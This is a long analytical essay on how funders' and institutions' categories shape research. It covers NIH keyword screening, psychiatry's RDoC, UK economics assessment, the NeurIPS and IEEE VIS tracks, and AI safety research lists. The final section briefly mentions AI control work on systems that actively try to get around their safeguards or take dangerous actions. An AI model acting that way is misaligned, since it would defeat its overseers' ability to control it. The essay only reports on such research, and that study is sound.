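The study also compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of the same 1,967 grants, so a change in who wins grants cannot explain the results. Sensitive words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words, though most projects in their second or third year have little scientific reason to drop "gender". This is the strongest evidence of relabelling in any of the American cases, but it covers only projects that kept their funding and doesn't show whether the scientists chose to make the deletions themselves.

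At least some researchers reword their work because the funder requires it. Jeremy Berg's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*, published by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, begins with a scientist whose grant the NIH renewed only after changes to the title and abstract. Berg then compared titles across 777 renewed grants and found that some changes only corrected typing errors, but others removed specific words. NIH guidance for staff (2025) describes a process that could lead to such changes. A text-analysis tool looks for projects that may not fit the agency's priorities, and staff must then review each one by hand and renegotiate it, or terminate it if renegotiation is impossible.

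The NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, denies that there is a list of banned words, and told a member of staff that anyone demanding deletions was acting against his orders. But a Senate committee's minority staff interviewed NIH employees and reported that the agency does use one, according to *US keywords*, a website that collects such lists. The site also describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, looking for humanities grants to cancel, asked ChatGPT whether each grant's description related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A synonym can get a project past a keyword search, but is less likely to get it past a reader or a language model. When officials screen this way, applicants probably have less room to relabel a project and more reason to change it or give it up.

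A new description can also become an obligation. In a November 2025 notice, NIH (2025) reminded universities that renegotiated aims, titles and abstracts are binding terms of the grant, and that it can terminate funding if recipients don't comply. A scientist who agreed to remove a comparison between racial groups from her aims, intending to make it anyway, would therefore risk losing her funding. A change made only to the wording may end up changing the research.

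Other researchers have no harmless synonym as easy to substitute as "weather extremes". In September 2026 more than a dozen of them sued the NIH, arguing that its screening of grants violates the right to free speech. Knott (2026) reports in *Researchers Accuse NIH of Viewpoint Discrimination in New Class Action Lawsuit* that one of them has spent four years studying whether structural racism raises rates of dementia among African Americans. In the ACLU's *Researchers Challenge NIH Screening of Grants for Disfavored Viewpoints* (2026), the surgeon Arghavan Salles says that she can no longer describe her work accurately because it concerns gender equity and sexual harassment. These statements come from one side of the lawsuit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026), the administration's stated reasons for its grant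 policies include saving money and aligning research with its wider aims.

### New categories for psychiatry

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) tried to change how psychiatrists divide up their subject. Most had organised studies around the diagnoses in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM, for example by comparing people with and without depression. In 2010 NIMH launched the Research Domain Criteria, or RDoC, a framework built around functions such as attention, reward learning and response to threat. A researcher might study reward learning in people with several diagnoses and in people with none. In 2013 NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, announced that it would move its research away from DSM categories.

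*Psychiatry and the Sociology of Novelty* (Pickersgill, 2019) reports interviews with 16 influential figures in American and British mental health research. A former leader of the institute thought that RDoC freed researchers from the "cognitive tyranny" of the DSM. Several others resented it as an executive decision by people who controlled the money. A British psychiatrist gave the plainest suggestion of relabelling. He said that many American researchers were privately very hostile to RDoC but knew they couldn't get funding unless they "went along with it". His account is second-hand, and he did not depend on the institute's money himself. He also exaggerated, because the institute never stopped funding research on traditional diagnoses.

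One prominent American scientist complained that RDoC funding calls ruled out applications from anyone who combined human and animal studies, just as researchers in the two areas had started working together. If so, the calls changed who could win funding, however applicants described their work.

In *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022), a group made up largely of staff at NIMH, which manages the framework, asks whether researchers adopted the approach for practical reasons. The group counts 17 RDoC funding calls and over 1,000 papers from the resulting grants. It is reassured by European funders' support for similar ideas. That support is some evidence that the ideas have merit, but little evidence of why an American applicant used them. The group also notes that most studies in the research literature are still of single diagnoses.

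In *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) used a language model to score the titles and abstracts of 8,897 NIMH projects that began between 2003 and 2023 on how far each project addressed the RDoC domains and spanned several diagnoses. The share of projects that spanned several diagnoses rose by about 1.1 percentage points a year. Perlis concludes that the institute's emphasis on RDoC had its intended effect.

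That conclusion is too strong. The period Perlis studied starts seven years before RDoC, and a single average slope cannot show whether growth sped up after 2010. He had only successful applications, so changes in reviewers' preferences could explain some of the rise. The model also scored the same short texts that applicants would reword if they were relabelling their work. Perlis rated 150 abstracts himself without seeing the model's scores, and his ratings agreed substantially with them, but this shows only that the model correctly identified what the abstracts claimed.

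Relabelling is unusually easy to check for in psychiatry, because a project that really crosses diagnoses has to recruit people with different diagnoses, and papers normally describe their participants. If an applicant won a grant to study reward learning across disorders but the resulting papers report only on depressed patients and healthy volunteers, the applicant probably relabelled the work. Neither Perlis nor Pickersgill compared proposals with the participants in the resulting papers.

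RDoC is also the clearest example so far of a funder revising its categories in response to the research it paid for. An advisory workgroup began considering changes in 2016 and reorganised the domain that covers reward in 2018. The head of NIMH's RDoC unit said that the first RDoC-funded grants were supplying new data for the revisions. A sixth domain, on movement and its control, followed in January 2019, after a report recommended it to the workgroup. *The Importance of Sensory Processing in Mental Health* recounts this process and proposes a further domain for sensory processing.

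By its own account, the institute named categories, paid for research under them, and changed the categories partly because of the results. This loop differs somewhat from Hacking's. In his example of multiple personality, the people classified changed their behaviour, which made the diagnosis out of date. The institute's old headings stopped fitting because researchers learned more about reward, and a funder should revise its list when that happens.

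It is also unclear whether researchers responded to the revised version. Perlis found no significant trend in the share of grants on movement, but his average covers 20 years and the domain had existed for only the last five. Meanwhile, the institute's staff were losing interest in the table of domains. Morris and colleagues write that science was moving too fast for the staff to keep it up to date, and that it risked becoming another prescriptive system of the kind RDoC was meant to replace. The staff began telling researchers to treat the entries as examples. Others are still proposing repairs. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (2025), for example, argues from brain-imaging data for splitting the cognitive domain. But applicants who can treat the categories as examples have less reason to fit their work to them, so the feedback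 may weaken.

### How proposals change when the funder names no topic

Applicants' descriptions also change when there is no category to fit. In 1921 the biochemist Otto Warburg sent Germany's main research funder a one-sentence application, "I require 10,000 marks", and received the full amount. Proposals are longer now. In *The Way We Ask for Money*, Serrano Velarde (2018) studied 80 successful proposals to the same funder, ten from organic chemists and ten from political scientists in each of 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005. All went to its open programme, where applicants choose their own subjects. The instructions to applicants had barely changed since 1977.

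The chemists' stated aims hardly changed in 30 years, but the way they justified their projects did. Most wanted to find better ways of making molecules. In 1975 a chemist could write that many groups had tried the problem without success and that the work plan was only a first orientation. By 1995 proposals contained preliminary studies and plans for avoiding failure, and by 2005 one applicant named a partner who would train the team in a difficult procedure. Applicants also began to avoid words that suggested failure. The political scientists changed both their aims and their justifications. They moved from describing to explaining, and detailed schedules replaced the "open research strategy" that one applicant in 1985 had called an absolute necessity.

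Serrano Velarde links these changes to tougher competition, especially after German reunification brought in more applicants. The sample is small and contains only successful proposals, so it can't show whether applicants learned to write differently or reviewers began to reject the old style. Either way, the chemists' proposals show that the presentation of research can change a great deal while its stated purpose stays the same, even when the funder hasn't named a topic. Some of the rewording that looks like a response to a funder's category would probably have happened anyway.

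Much larger samples show a similar drift in tone. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, examined 901,717 abstracts of successful NIH applications from 1985 to 2020 and found 130 promotional adjectives that had become more frequent. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, found that 133 of 139 such adjectives had also increased in about 2.4 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research, in step with the applications. They think this is partly because scientists carry the language over from one to the other. A general fashion for livelier prose could also have raised both. But if Millar and colleagues are right, a paper's abstract is a poor independent check on a proposal, which weakens studies that use abstracts to test whether a funding call changed the work.

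### Would scientists go back to their old labels?

All this could support the cynical view that scientists write whatever a funder wants to read and then carry on as before. The physicist Richard Jones considered this view in *The irresistible rise of nano-gizmology*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. Social scientists at Lancaster University had asked him whether nanoscientists would go back to being chemists and physicists if nanotechnology went out of fashion and the word "nano" doomed any application containing it. His first reaction was that they would relabel their work again and nothing else would change.

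On reflection, Jones changed his mind, because two developments had accompanied the label and seemed likely to outlast it. Nanoscientists had got used to working across disciplines, which had been very rare in universities twenty years earlier. They had also become less interested in testing theories and characterising materials, and more interested in making "gizmos" that did something, even if they were far from being products. Jones thought this had changed how scientists judged each other's work.

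He was relying on his own impressions, and he says only that the changes accompanied the label. The editorial policies of *Nature* and *Science* also showed the taste for gizmos, and could have encouraged it without nanotechnology. The case for the first change is stronger. The Slate essay, whose author was thoroughly tired of the nanotechnology "brand", also credits the investment with transforming interdisciplinary research. Rip and Voß likewise expect the new institutes and journals to outlast the hype.

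Suppose the sorghum scientist from the earlier examples renames her drought project "climate resilience" without intending to change the research. Her application now goes to a panel that includes a climate modeller, who asks what happens to the roots at 40°C, and she doesn't know. At the funder's annual meeting she sits next to someone who works on flooding. The following spring, a student who wants to study heat applies to join her laboratory because of its new name. Five years later she is doing different experiments. The relabelling caused this change, but a study that stopped after two years would have recorded only the new name.

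This answers the cynic only if it happens often, and nobody in these four cases followed a group of relabellers long enough to find out. The reverse can also happen. Some of Kempner's respondents worried that deleting keywords made innovative grants harder to find, and a scientist whose work is hard to find may miss the colleague who would have changed her mind. Substitute terms can also last. Austin Becker, who studies ports at the University of Rhode Island, told Grist that he replaced "climate" with "coastal resilience" during the first Trump administration and has "just stuck with that ever since".

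American climate scientists now face a situation close to the one the social scientists in Lancaster imagined, because a familiar word can get an application rejected. If Jones's argument applies to them, those who found new collaborators while their work had the old name will keep them after they rename it. Lists of co-authors might reveal this, though counts of words in grant abstracts won't, because scientists have much less reason to edit the lists for a funder.

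## Effects of categories in hiring, research assessment and conferences

Categories affect research through hiring mainly by influencing who gets the job, and this effect can outlast the category. If a department advertises for someone in "climate resilience" and appoints a flooding specialist, she may stay for thirty years and train students to work on flooding, even if the funder drops the category after five. Renaming a grant application is easier to reverse, because the scientist can go back to the old name the following year.

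A search committee uses a candidate's field to decide which journals count as good, whom to ask for an opinion and which courses she could teach. Someone who spends half her time on sorghum roots and half on rainfall models is harder to judge. The plant scientists on the committee may want more experiments, and the climate scientists may want more detailed models. *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar pattern in earlier studies of peer review. Research between disciplines often has to satisfy two sets of standards, and assessors, even on mixed panels, tend to judge it by the standards of their own discipline or of the one that seems most relevant.

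### Do specialists have better careers?

If committees find it easier to judge people who fit a field, specialists should do better than generalists. But specialists might also do better because they are more skilled. *Specialization and Career Dynamics*, a study of Indian civil servants from 1974 to 2008, tries to separate these explanations and finds that specialisation helped officials throughout their careers. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, by de Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner, reports a benefit for scientists too. However, civil service promotions are only a loose guide to academic hiring, and the scientists' rewards could come from skill, from being easy to judge, or from both.

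*Facets of specialization and its relation to career success* (Heiberger, Munoz-Najar Galvez and McFarland, 2021) comes closer to measuring hiring. It analyses over 80,000 sociology dissertations from US universities to see which graduates went on to supervise doctoral students, which normally requires a post at a research university. A text-analysis program identified each dissertation's topics. Certain topics and novel combinations of topics improved a graduate's chances of becoming a supervisor, but writing a narrowly focused thesis made no substantial difference.

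These results don't fit the simple view that people who work across fields are at a disadvantage. A new combination of subjects may still be easy to classify if one of them matches the advertised post. The advantage of certain topics could arise because departments hire by topic, or because abler students are better at spotting growing subjects.

Nobody seems to have published a study linking the fields named in job advertisements to the topics that doctoral students then choose. Such a study would be hard to do well, because departments advertise in subjects that are already growing, and students can see that growth too. One option would be to find posts whose field a donor had chosen for personal reasons, then check whether students at other universities moved towards those fields, because students at the same university would also be responding to a new supervisor. There may be too few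 such posts to produce a visible effect.

### Research assessment and UK economics

There is much more evidence about research assessment in Britain. Universities used to receive research money roughly in proportion to their student numbers. In 1986 the body that distributed the money began to rate departments. About 16.5% of the money depended on the ratings at first, and over 90% did from 1992. Each department submitted its staff's publications to a panel for its subject, so a piece of research had to count as good economics, or good history, to earn the department any money.

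Lee, Pham and Gu (2013), in *The UK Research Assessment Exercise and the narrowing of UK economics*, argue that the exercise helped to remove heterodox economics from the leading departments. Heterodox schools, such as Marxian and post-Keynesian economics, depart from mainstream theory. Economists widely believed that the panel judged publications by the Diamond List, an economist's 1989 list of 27 core journals. The panel did not officially use the list, but departments that submitted a larger share of Diamond articles tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.74 in 1992 and 0.88 in 2008, where 1 would be a perfect match.

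Departments acted on what they thought the assessors wanted, much as American law schools did with their magazine ranking. In their submissions for 2001 and 2008, 19 of the 25 highest-rated departments in England named particular Diamond journals as world-class. Some departments pressured staff whose research didn't suit these journals. According to the 2012 working paper by Lee, Pham and Gu, those staff eventually complied, moved to other departments or left the university. Complying is redirection, and moving or leaving is selection, but the working paper does not give the number of staff who did each.

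Diamond articles rose from 18% of submissions in 1992 to 28% in 2001 and 39% in 2008. The first effect was on the form of publication. Between 1992 and 2001, journal articles of any kind rose from 60% of submissions to 89% as departments stopped submitting books and chapters, while the Diamond journals' share of those articles barely changed (31% and then 32%). Submissions became more concentrated in the favoured Diamond journals only after 2001, when their share of articles grew to 44%.

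The working paper also counts heterodox economists by where they worked. The totals in the last row add up its figures.

| Heterodox economists in England | 1996–2000 | 2002–03 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In economics departments with a research rating | 83 | 48 | 33 |
| In other economics departments | 47 | 58 | 45 |
| Outside economics departments | 24 | 48 | 57 |
| Total | 154 | 154 | 135 |

The number of heterodox economists in rated departments fell by 60%, but their total number fell by only 12%. Many apparently continued their work under another heading, often in business schools. Between 2001 and 2008, heterodox submissions to the economics panel also fell, from about 73 to about 27, while those to other panels rose from about 112 to about 130.

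Some economists may have moved between rows of the table without changing jobs. English universities made 38 submissions to the economics panel in 1996 and only 28 in 2008. A heterodox economist whose department stopped submitting would move from the first row to the second.

Lee and colleagues describe a process that reinforces itself. The Royal Economic Society asked the heads of economics departments for names, then put forward most of the candidates for the panel. The panel's ratings influenced whom departments hired, and the heads of those departments then helped to choose the next panel. This would be convergence in Bowker and Star's sense, because each round leaves fewer people in the field who don't fit the panel's idea of it. Of the 30 economists who served on the panels, 28 were mainstream. The other two made up nearly 7% of the total, while only 3.2% of the 1992 submissions for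 which Lee and colleagues had data were heterodox, so the panels were hardly less diverse than the research they assessed.

### Was economics narrowing anyway?

The argument's main weakness is that it has no comparison country. Mainstream economists also dominate in the United States, which has no national research assessment of this kind. Lee and colleagues mention economists at Chicago and Princeton who compare heterodox economics to astrology or creationism, so hostility to it exists without a British panel. If heterodox economists lost ground at the same pace in countries without assessment, the British exercise may have affected little more than which departments they left first.

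The figures also lack a good "before" period because they start in 1992, when the ratings already determined how most of the money was allocated. Lee and colleagues point out that over 80% of the economists hired just after the 1992 exercise were mainstream, but so were about 97% of submissions that year, so this does not show a bias in hiring.

Lee made his prediction in advance. In *The Research Assessment Exercise, the state and the dominance of mainstream economics*, Lee (2007) recalls concluding in earlier work that reliance on the Diamond List would push departments to favour mainstream economists when hiring and promoting. The early prediction gives his account some support, though a general decline would have fulfilled it too. The same is true of a later analysis of the 2014 exercise, whose findings an LSE (2021) blog post calls "fully consistent" with Lee's. Lee also had a stake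 in the question, since he described himself as a heterodox economist (Times Higher Education, *REF 'risks narrowing economics'*).

Submissions are also an imperfect record of what economists study. *Measuring research excellence amongst economics lecturers in the UK* finds that universities submitted only 54% of their economics lecturers to the 2014 exercise, and that they seem to have chosen them largely for their working papers and publications in better journals. A lecturer who wrote heterodox books could have kept writing them without appearing in the data.

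Defenders of the exercise can reply that it was meant to reward quality, not variety. *The Objective Measurement of World-Leading Research* looked at 450 outstanding journal articles from 2008 to 2014 and found that the UK had produced 12% of them, up from 10% in the previous assessment period. The difference is only nine articles, which could easily be due to chance. A discipline can also improve by this measure while becoming narrower.

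It is fairly clear that heterodox economists moved out of the rated departments, and judging by the departments' own statements, assessment probably sped this up. It is unknown how much of the change assessment caused, but one way to find out would be to compare British departments with similar ones abroad, starting in the early 1980s.

### Journal rankings and interdisciplinary research

The heterodox economists who moved to business schools encountered another list, the Association of Business Schools (ABS) ranking, which sorts journals into five grades from 1 to 4*. British business schools use these grades in hiring and promotion. Assessment panels did not formally use journal rankings in 2008, but Rafols and colleagues cite studies showing that the rank of the journals a department published in was by far the best predictor of its result.

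Rafols and colleagues compared three leading business schools with three university units for innovation studies, which is research on how new technologies and practices arise and spread. They measured how widely each group's papers from 2006 to 2010 ranged across disciplines, using the formula

diversity = Σ *pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of papers in discipline *i*, *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between disciplines *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs. Two disciplines are far apart if their papers have little in common in what they cite. The result is the average distance between the disciplines of two papers drawn at random. If a group divides its papers equally between two disciplines that are 0.2 apart, its diversity is 0.1. If the two disciplines are 0.9 apart, it is 0.45.

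The innovation units scored between 0.73 and 0.81, and the business schools between 0.60 and 0.72. The same formula, applied to the ABS list, gave 0.78 for the lowest grade of journals and 0.57 for the highest, which consists mostly of journals in management, business and finance. The highest grade has few journals, which explains part of the difference. The innovation units' papers averaged grades of 2.5 to 2.8 (counting 4* as 5), compared with 3.0 to 3.9 for the business schools. The ABS list covered 93% of London Business School's papers but only 43% of those from the Edinburgh innovation unit.

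The business schools had a clear lead only in the ABS grades. The Sussex innovation unit had 5.1 citations per paper, about the same as London Business School, while Edinburgh had the fewest of the six groups, at 2.7. Because some fields cite much more than others, Rafols and colleagues also divided each citation by the number of references in the citing paper, and Edinburgh then came first. With only six groups and large margins of error, none of these citation orderings is reliable.

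If citations are a fair standard, this is good evidence that the list undervalues innovation research. It is weaker evidence of a bias against interdisciplinary work, because the people who draw up the list work in business schools and may just prefer business subjects. In that case, someone who published only in chemistry journals would also do badly. The practical result for an innovation researcher at a business school is the same either way.

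Earlier evidence on assessment was mixed. In a survey of 5,505 people about the 1996 exercise, 51% of researchers thought it discouraged interdisciplinary research and 24% thought it encouraged it, yet the study found no systematic discrimination in the ratings. Rafols and colleagues reanalysed the survey data and found that the best scores went to people who spent 30–40% of their time on interdisciplinary work, while those who spent more did worse. A study of 185 Dutch physics programmes found no bias.

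Rafols and colleagues worry that researchers will become more compliant with their disciplines over time, but they found no significant trend in the groups' diversity over five years, which is a short period. Their study therefore documents a pressure on researchers but not a response to it.

### A new track at NeurIPS

A conference can create a category all at once, which should make the category's effects easier to see. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems). Until then it had accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets, according to Vanschoren and Yeung in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*. They attribute this partly to reviewing rules designed for papers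 about algorithms. For example, reviewers were not supposed to know who had written a paper, but authors often can't hide who is hosting a dataset.

Vanschoren and Yeung's *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* reports that the track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174. That is more than ten times as many accepted papers of this kind as before. The later figures for the track come from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The main track's totals for 2021 and 2023 come from Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, and the 2024 total comes from its older site. The 2025 total comes from a forum user called root, who summarised the organisers' reports.

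| Year | Datasets and benchmarks submissions | Main track submissions | First as a percentage of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 9,122 | 5.3% |
| 2023 | 987 | 12,345 | 8.0% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 15,671 | 11.6% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 21,575 | 9.2% |

The new track grew much faster than the conference until 2024. In 2025 it grew by 10% while the main track grew by 38%. (NeurIPS describes the track's submissions as doubling every year until 2024, but they took two years to double from 484 to 987.)

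Most of the first year's papers probably describe research that would have existed without the track. The organisers announced it in the same year as its June and August deadlines, and few people can build a dataset and write it up that quickly. Hardly any of these papers could have gone to the main track instead, since it had accepted so few papers of this kind. Some would presumably have gone to other venues, since about a fifth of the accepted papers concerned computer vision and 15% concerned language, and both subjects have large conferences of their own. Others might have stayed online as unpublished reports.

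Authors whose papers fit either track also had a reason to choose the new one. In 2021 it accepted 36% of submissions, compared with 26% in the main track, and NeurIPS told authors that the choice was ultimately theirs. Someone who had tested a new method on a new dataset could make the dataset the main contribution and move the method to a later section. This incentive had gone by 2024, when the acceptance rates were almost equal, at 25.3% in the new track and 25.8% in the main track.

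The later growth could include more redirection, because by 2024 researchers had had time to start building datasets with the track in mind. But chatbots and other large language models spread during the same years, and their developers needed new ways to test them, so research on evaluation would have grown even without the track. No published study seems to have separated these explanations. A researcher could start by counting dataset and benchmark papers across the main machine-learning venues and preprint servers before and after 2021. If the track mostly drew papers from other venues, NeurIPS's share would have risen without much change in the total.

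In 2025 the NeurIPS chairs noticed that some papers, most often those on benchmarks and evaluations, did not clearly belong to one track. For 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and widened it to cover research on evaluation itself, including some that authors had previously sent to the main track. In its call for papers, NeurIPS also expects authors to explain what claims their dataset can support. An author could do this by adding a paragraph, which is close to relabelling, or by running new tests.

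This is nearly a complete feedback loop. The track gave benchmark papers a venue, authors submitted more of them, the boundary became harder to draw, and the organisers redrew it. Vanschoren helped announce the track in 2021 and was one of the chairs who renamed it, so the same person could see the submissions change and respond. However, the chairs attribute the new name to the growing importance of evaluation as models become more standardised, which may have little to do with the track.

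### Three visualisation conferences become six areas

In 2021 IEEE VIS, a conference on data visualisation, replaced its three component conferences (visual analytics, information visualisation and scientific visualisation) with six areas, including Applications and Analytics & Decisions. To choose the six, Munzner, Endert and colleagues (2019, *2020 reVISe Proposal*) sorted papers from 2017 and 2018 into various possible schemes, looking for areas that made intellectual sense and would each attract about 100 submissions. They considered an area with fewer than 50 too small, and one with more than 150 too large for its chairs to manage.

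Submissions to IEEE VIS fell from 585 in 2020 to 442 in 2021, then rose to 460 in 2022 and to 539, 544 and 537 in the next three years. IEEE VIS's *2025 VIS Area Curation Committee Executive Summary* (2025) attributes the 2020 peak to the pandemic and an extra month before the deadline. Because the baseline is that one abnormal year, these totals can't show whether the new areas attracted or deterred research.

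IEEE VIS's submission counts by area are not much more informative. The Applications area grew from 100 submissions in 2021 to 123 in 2023, but its share of the conference stayed at 23%. In 2024 it rose to 154 submissions, or 28%. Visualisation researchers may have been doing more applied work, or more of them may have chosen that area for their papers. In a survey of authors that year, 25 of the 103 who replied said they could have submitted to another area, according to the conference's *2024 VIS Area Curation Committee Executive Summary* (2024). Only six had found no suitable area. If a quarter of authors could choose between areas, an area can grow or shrink substantially without any change in the papers.

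Readers also cannot use the conference's own labels to follow a subject across the change. IEEE VIS's *The VIS 2021 Area Model* explains that the old conferences don't correspond to the new areas, and that authors from all three spread across nearly all six. Someone who wanted to know whether scientific visualisation had declined would have to read the papers. The sorting of the 2017 and 2018 papers is an unusually good starting point, because people could sort recent papers by the same rules without looking at the area each author had chosen.

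The Analytics & Decisions area accepted only 14.9% of submissions in 2025, while the conference as a whole accepted over 22%. The area's chairs told the committee that integrated systems are complicated to design and evaluate, and often lack a single obvious technical contribution. Reviewers seem to struggle with these papers as search committees do with candidates who work in two fields. The committee reports a concern that the area has entered a "self-reinforcing downward spiral". It doesn't explain how, but authors might move strong papers to safer areas, leaving weaker ones behind and lowering the acceptance rate further. Authors in the 2024 survey named this area most often as a possible alternative to their own, so many papers could probably move into or out of it.

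The committee's job is to notice when the areas no longer suit the research, so revising them is part of the conference's routine. So far its main proposals have been about workload. In 2024 it considered splitting Applications, appointing more chairs, or asking authors for a second choice of area and moving papers between areas. It thought the last option was the most promising way to balance the areas. If the conference adopts it, some papers will change category because their first area had too many submissions.

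## Who writes AI safety's lists of research areas, and who uses them

No professional body sets subject headings for AI safety. A small survey team writes the most detailed list, funders write shorter ones when they have money to give away, and scientists and officials have agreed on others at international meetings. These groups share several members, so their lists could resemble each other even if no one copied.

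### How the *Shallow review* is made

The *Shallow review* began in 2023 as an index of every line of work its authors had heard of that at least one person had recently been pursuing. They argued that nobody can improve how a field divides its resources without knowing the current division. Where they could, they estimated how many people worked full time on each agenda, who paid for it and how much. The entry on performative prediction, for instance, listed one researcher and $33,200 in funding.

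The authors have since become more systematic. In 2024 they also searched preprints and conference papers, though they still described their criterion for inclusion as "vibes". For the 2025 edition, according to the *Methodology* page, they gathered every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers, and a year of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss the field. A language model discarded irrelevant links and suggested an agenda for each of the others. It made systematic omissions, so the authors sorted the filtered links again by hand.

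They also tried getting AI to derive the headings from the papers, but the results weren't very good. Instead they started from the previous year's list, their own expertise and the first papers they had collected, then split and merged agendas as they wrote. They had ten friends in AI safety review the draft, and asked 50 researchers to check the parts closest to their own work.

The search finds a paper on making chatbots robust if its abstract contains "AI safety". If the abstract only uses "reliability", the authors will find the paper only if one of the 120 known researchers wrote it or they come across it some other way, such as through a newsletter. Relabelling alone can therefore bring a paper to the authors' attention, although they still decide whether it belongs.

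The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. The 2024 review noted that sorting by agenda leaves out exploratory work without a manifesto. A student who uses the review to choose a subject will see little of the research that does not yet have a name.

Researchers also identify with some of the named agendas much more than with others. The review contrasts Anthropic's very coherent research on circuits, the small mechanisms inside a model, with "iterative alignment", its own label for improving a model by adjusting its outputs. It estimates that more than 500 people do this at AI companies, and calls the agenda "leaderless and unselfconscious". Most of those people probably don't see themselves as part of it, so they have little reason to react to how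 the review describes it. A group of two or three researchers with its own heading is much more likely to notice how it is described.

### Corrections from the people listed

Some groups did notice. Under the 2024 edition, the researcher behind an entry called "Altair agent foundations" asked the authors to rename it "Dovetail research". He had not yet used the new name publicly, but thought listing it would help people who searched for it later. The authors made the change. He also narrowed their estimate of his group's size from "1–10" to 2, and disputed one of the problems they thought his research might help solve.

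Other readers wanted new categories. One described his own work as "general intelligence foundations" and asked for a place in the spreadsheet. Another proposed an agenda called "Understand ourselves", which did not appear in the next edition. So people on the list can affect its wording and others can ask to be added, but the authors don't accept every proposal.

The 2025 edition needed a more basic correction. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the review, reported that the links to its three publications were right but the titles did not match any real paper. The entry also cited a critique that did not seem to exist, with a placeholder for its web address. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors. This is one entry out of about 70, and AE Studio had an obvious reason to check it. There may have been nobody who checked the entries for large,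 leaderless agendas as carefully.

Several people have helped produce the list and also had their own research classified in it. The 2023 edition listed Tomáš Gavenčiak as a researcher on two agendas, and he helped write the 2025 edition. The 2025 reviewers included Steve Byrnes, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, who are each closely associated with an agenda on the list. Their knowledge probably made the entries more accurate, but their role also gave them some influence over how newcomers would see their own research and its competitors.

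### What changed between editions

In 2023 the review had four main headings: understanding existing models, controlling them, getting AI to solve the problem, and theory. The 2024 edition added "safety by design" and a miscellaneous section. The 2025 edition replaced the division between control and understanding with one between black-box and white-box methods, and gave evaluations their own top-level section because there were so many of them. It also added sections on topics including training data, the written rules that companies give their models, and systems made of several AIs.

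The review describes the 2025 agendas as "less charisma-based" and more about types of solution. One example is the work of Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, on keeping AI systems safe even if they actively try to get around their safeguards. In 2023 the review listed this work as "Redwood: control evaluations" and guessed that about ten people worked on it. By 2024 the heading was "Control evaluations", and by 2025 it was "Control", with 22 publications.

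The new name makes the agenda easier to join. Someone who wanted to work on "Redwood: control evaluations" would think of applying to Redwood, whereas a doctoral student anywhere can work on "Control". But the authors may have dropped Redwood's name because people elsewhere had already taken up the subject. In that case, any later growth would be a poor measure of the new heading's effect.

Moving evaluations to the top level looks more like revision, although the authors may have found some of the extra work because they searched more widely.

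Donors on the grant platform Manifund funded the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, with top-up funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also paid for the 2025 edition. The review's authors originally hoped to show funders what others had already paid for, but they found this hard and no longer collect funding figures. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants drawn from public sources, now provides some of this information.

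The 2025 edition covers research up to 30 November 2025, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One of the authors said in the comments that they were thinking of updating the review continuously instead of once a year. That would suit readers, but without dated copies it would be harder to tell later when a heading changed and whether the research had changed first.

### What the funders' lists ask for

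Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) described its limits more openly than funding calls usually do. Staff chose the 21 research areas with their technical advisers, and warned that the choice was biased towards subjects the grant assessors already knew. They did not present the areas as the most important in AI safety, and expected their priorities to change.

The areas fell into five clusters, and the stars for favourite topics were unevenly spread among them.

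| Cluster | Areas | Starred |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning (attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses) | 5 | 4 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 |

The stars on the foundation's list suggest that it cared most about adversarial research, although transparency has the most areas. Transparency here mainly means interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. Anyone who uses a funder's list to judge its priorities needs to know which topics its staff hoped to fund.

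Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy published a separate guide with eligibility criteria, key papers and example projects for each area. Staff also warned applicants that they might have to connect their proposals to the foundation's motivations. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million, so many applicants would have had good reason to reword their proposals to match the guide. They could easily do this in 300 words, but a match in wording alone would have been harder to keep up through the later stages, which included a research plan, a budget and usually a conversation with staff.

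Staff described the call as partly an experiment to learn about the demand for funding. They could have learned from the applications which headings attracted researchers. There is no published account of what they concluded or of how many people applied under each heading.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, funds research on two challenges through its Alignment Project: stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and designing systems that don't attempt them. *Our priority research areas* arranges the questions under these challenges by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. AISI wanted people from many fields to apply, and suggested that they go straight to the part on their own subject.

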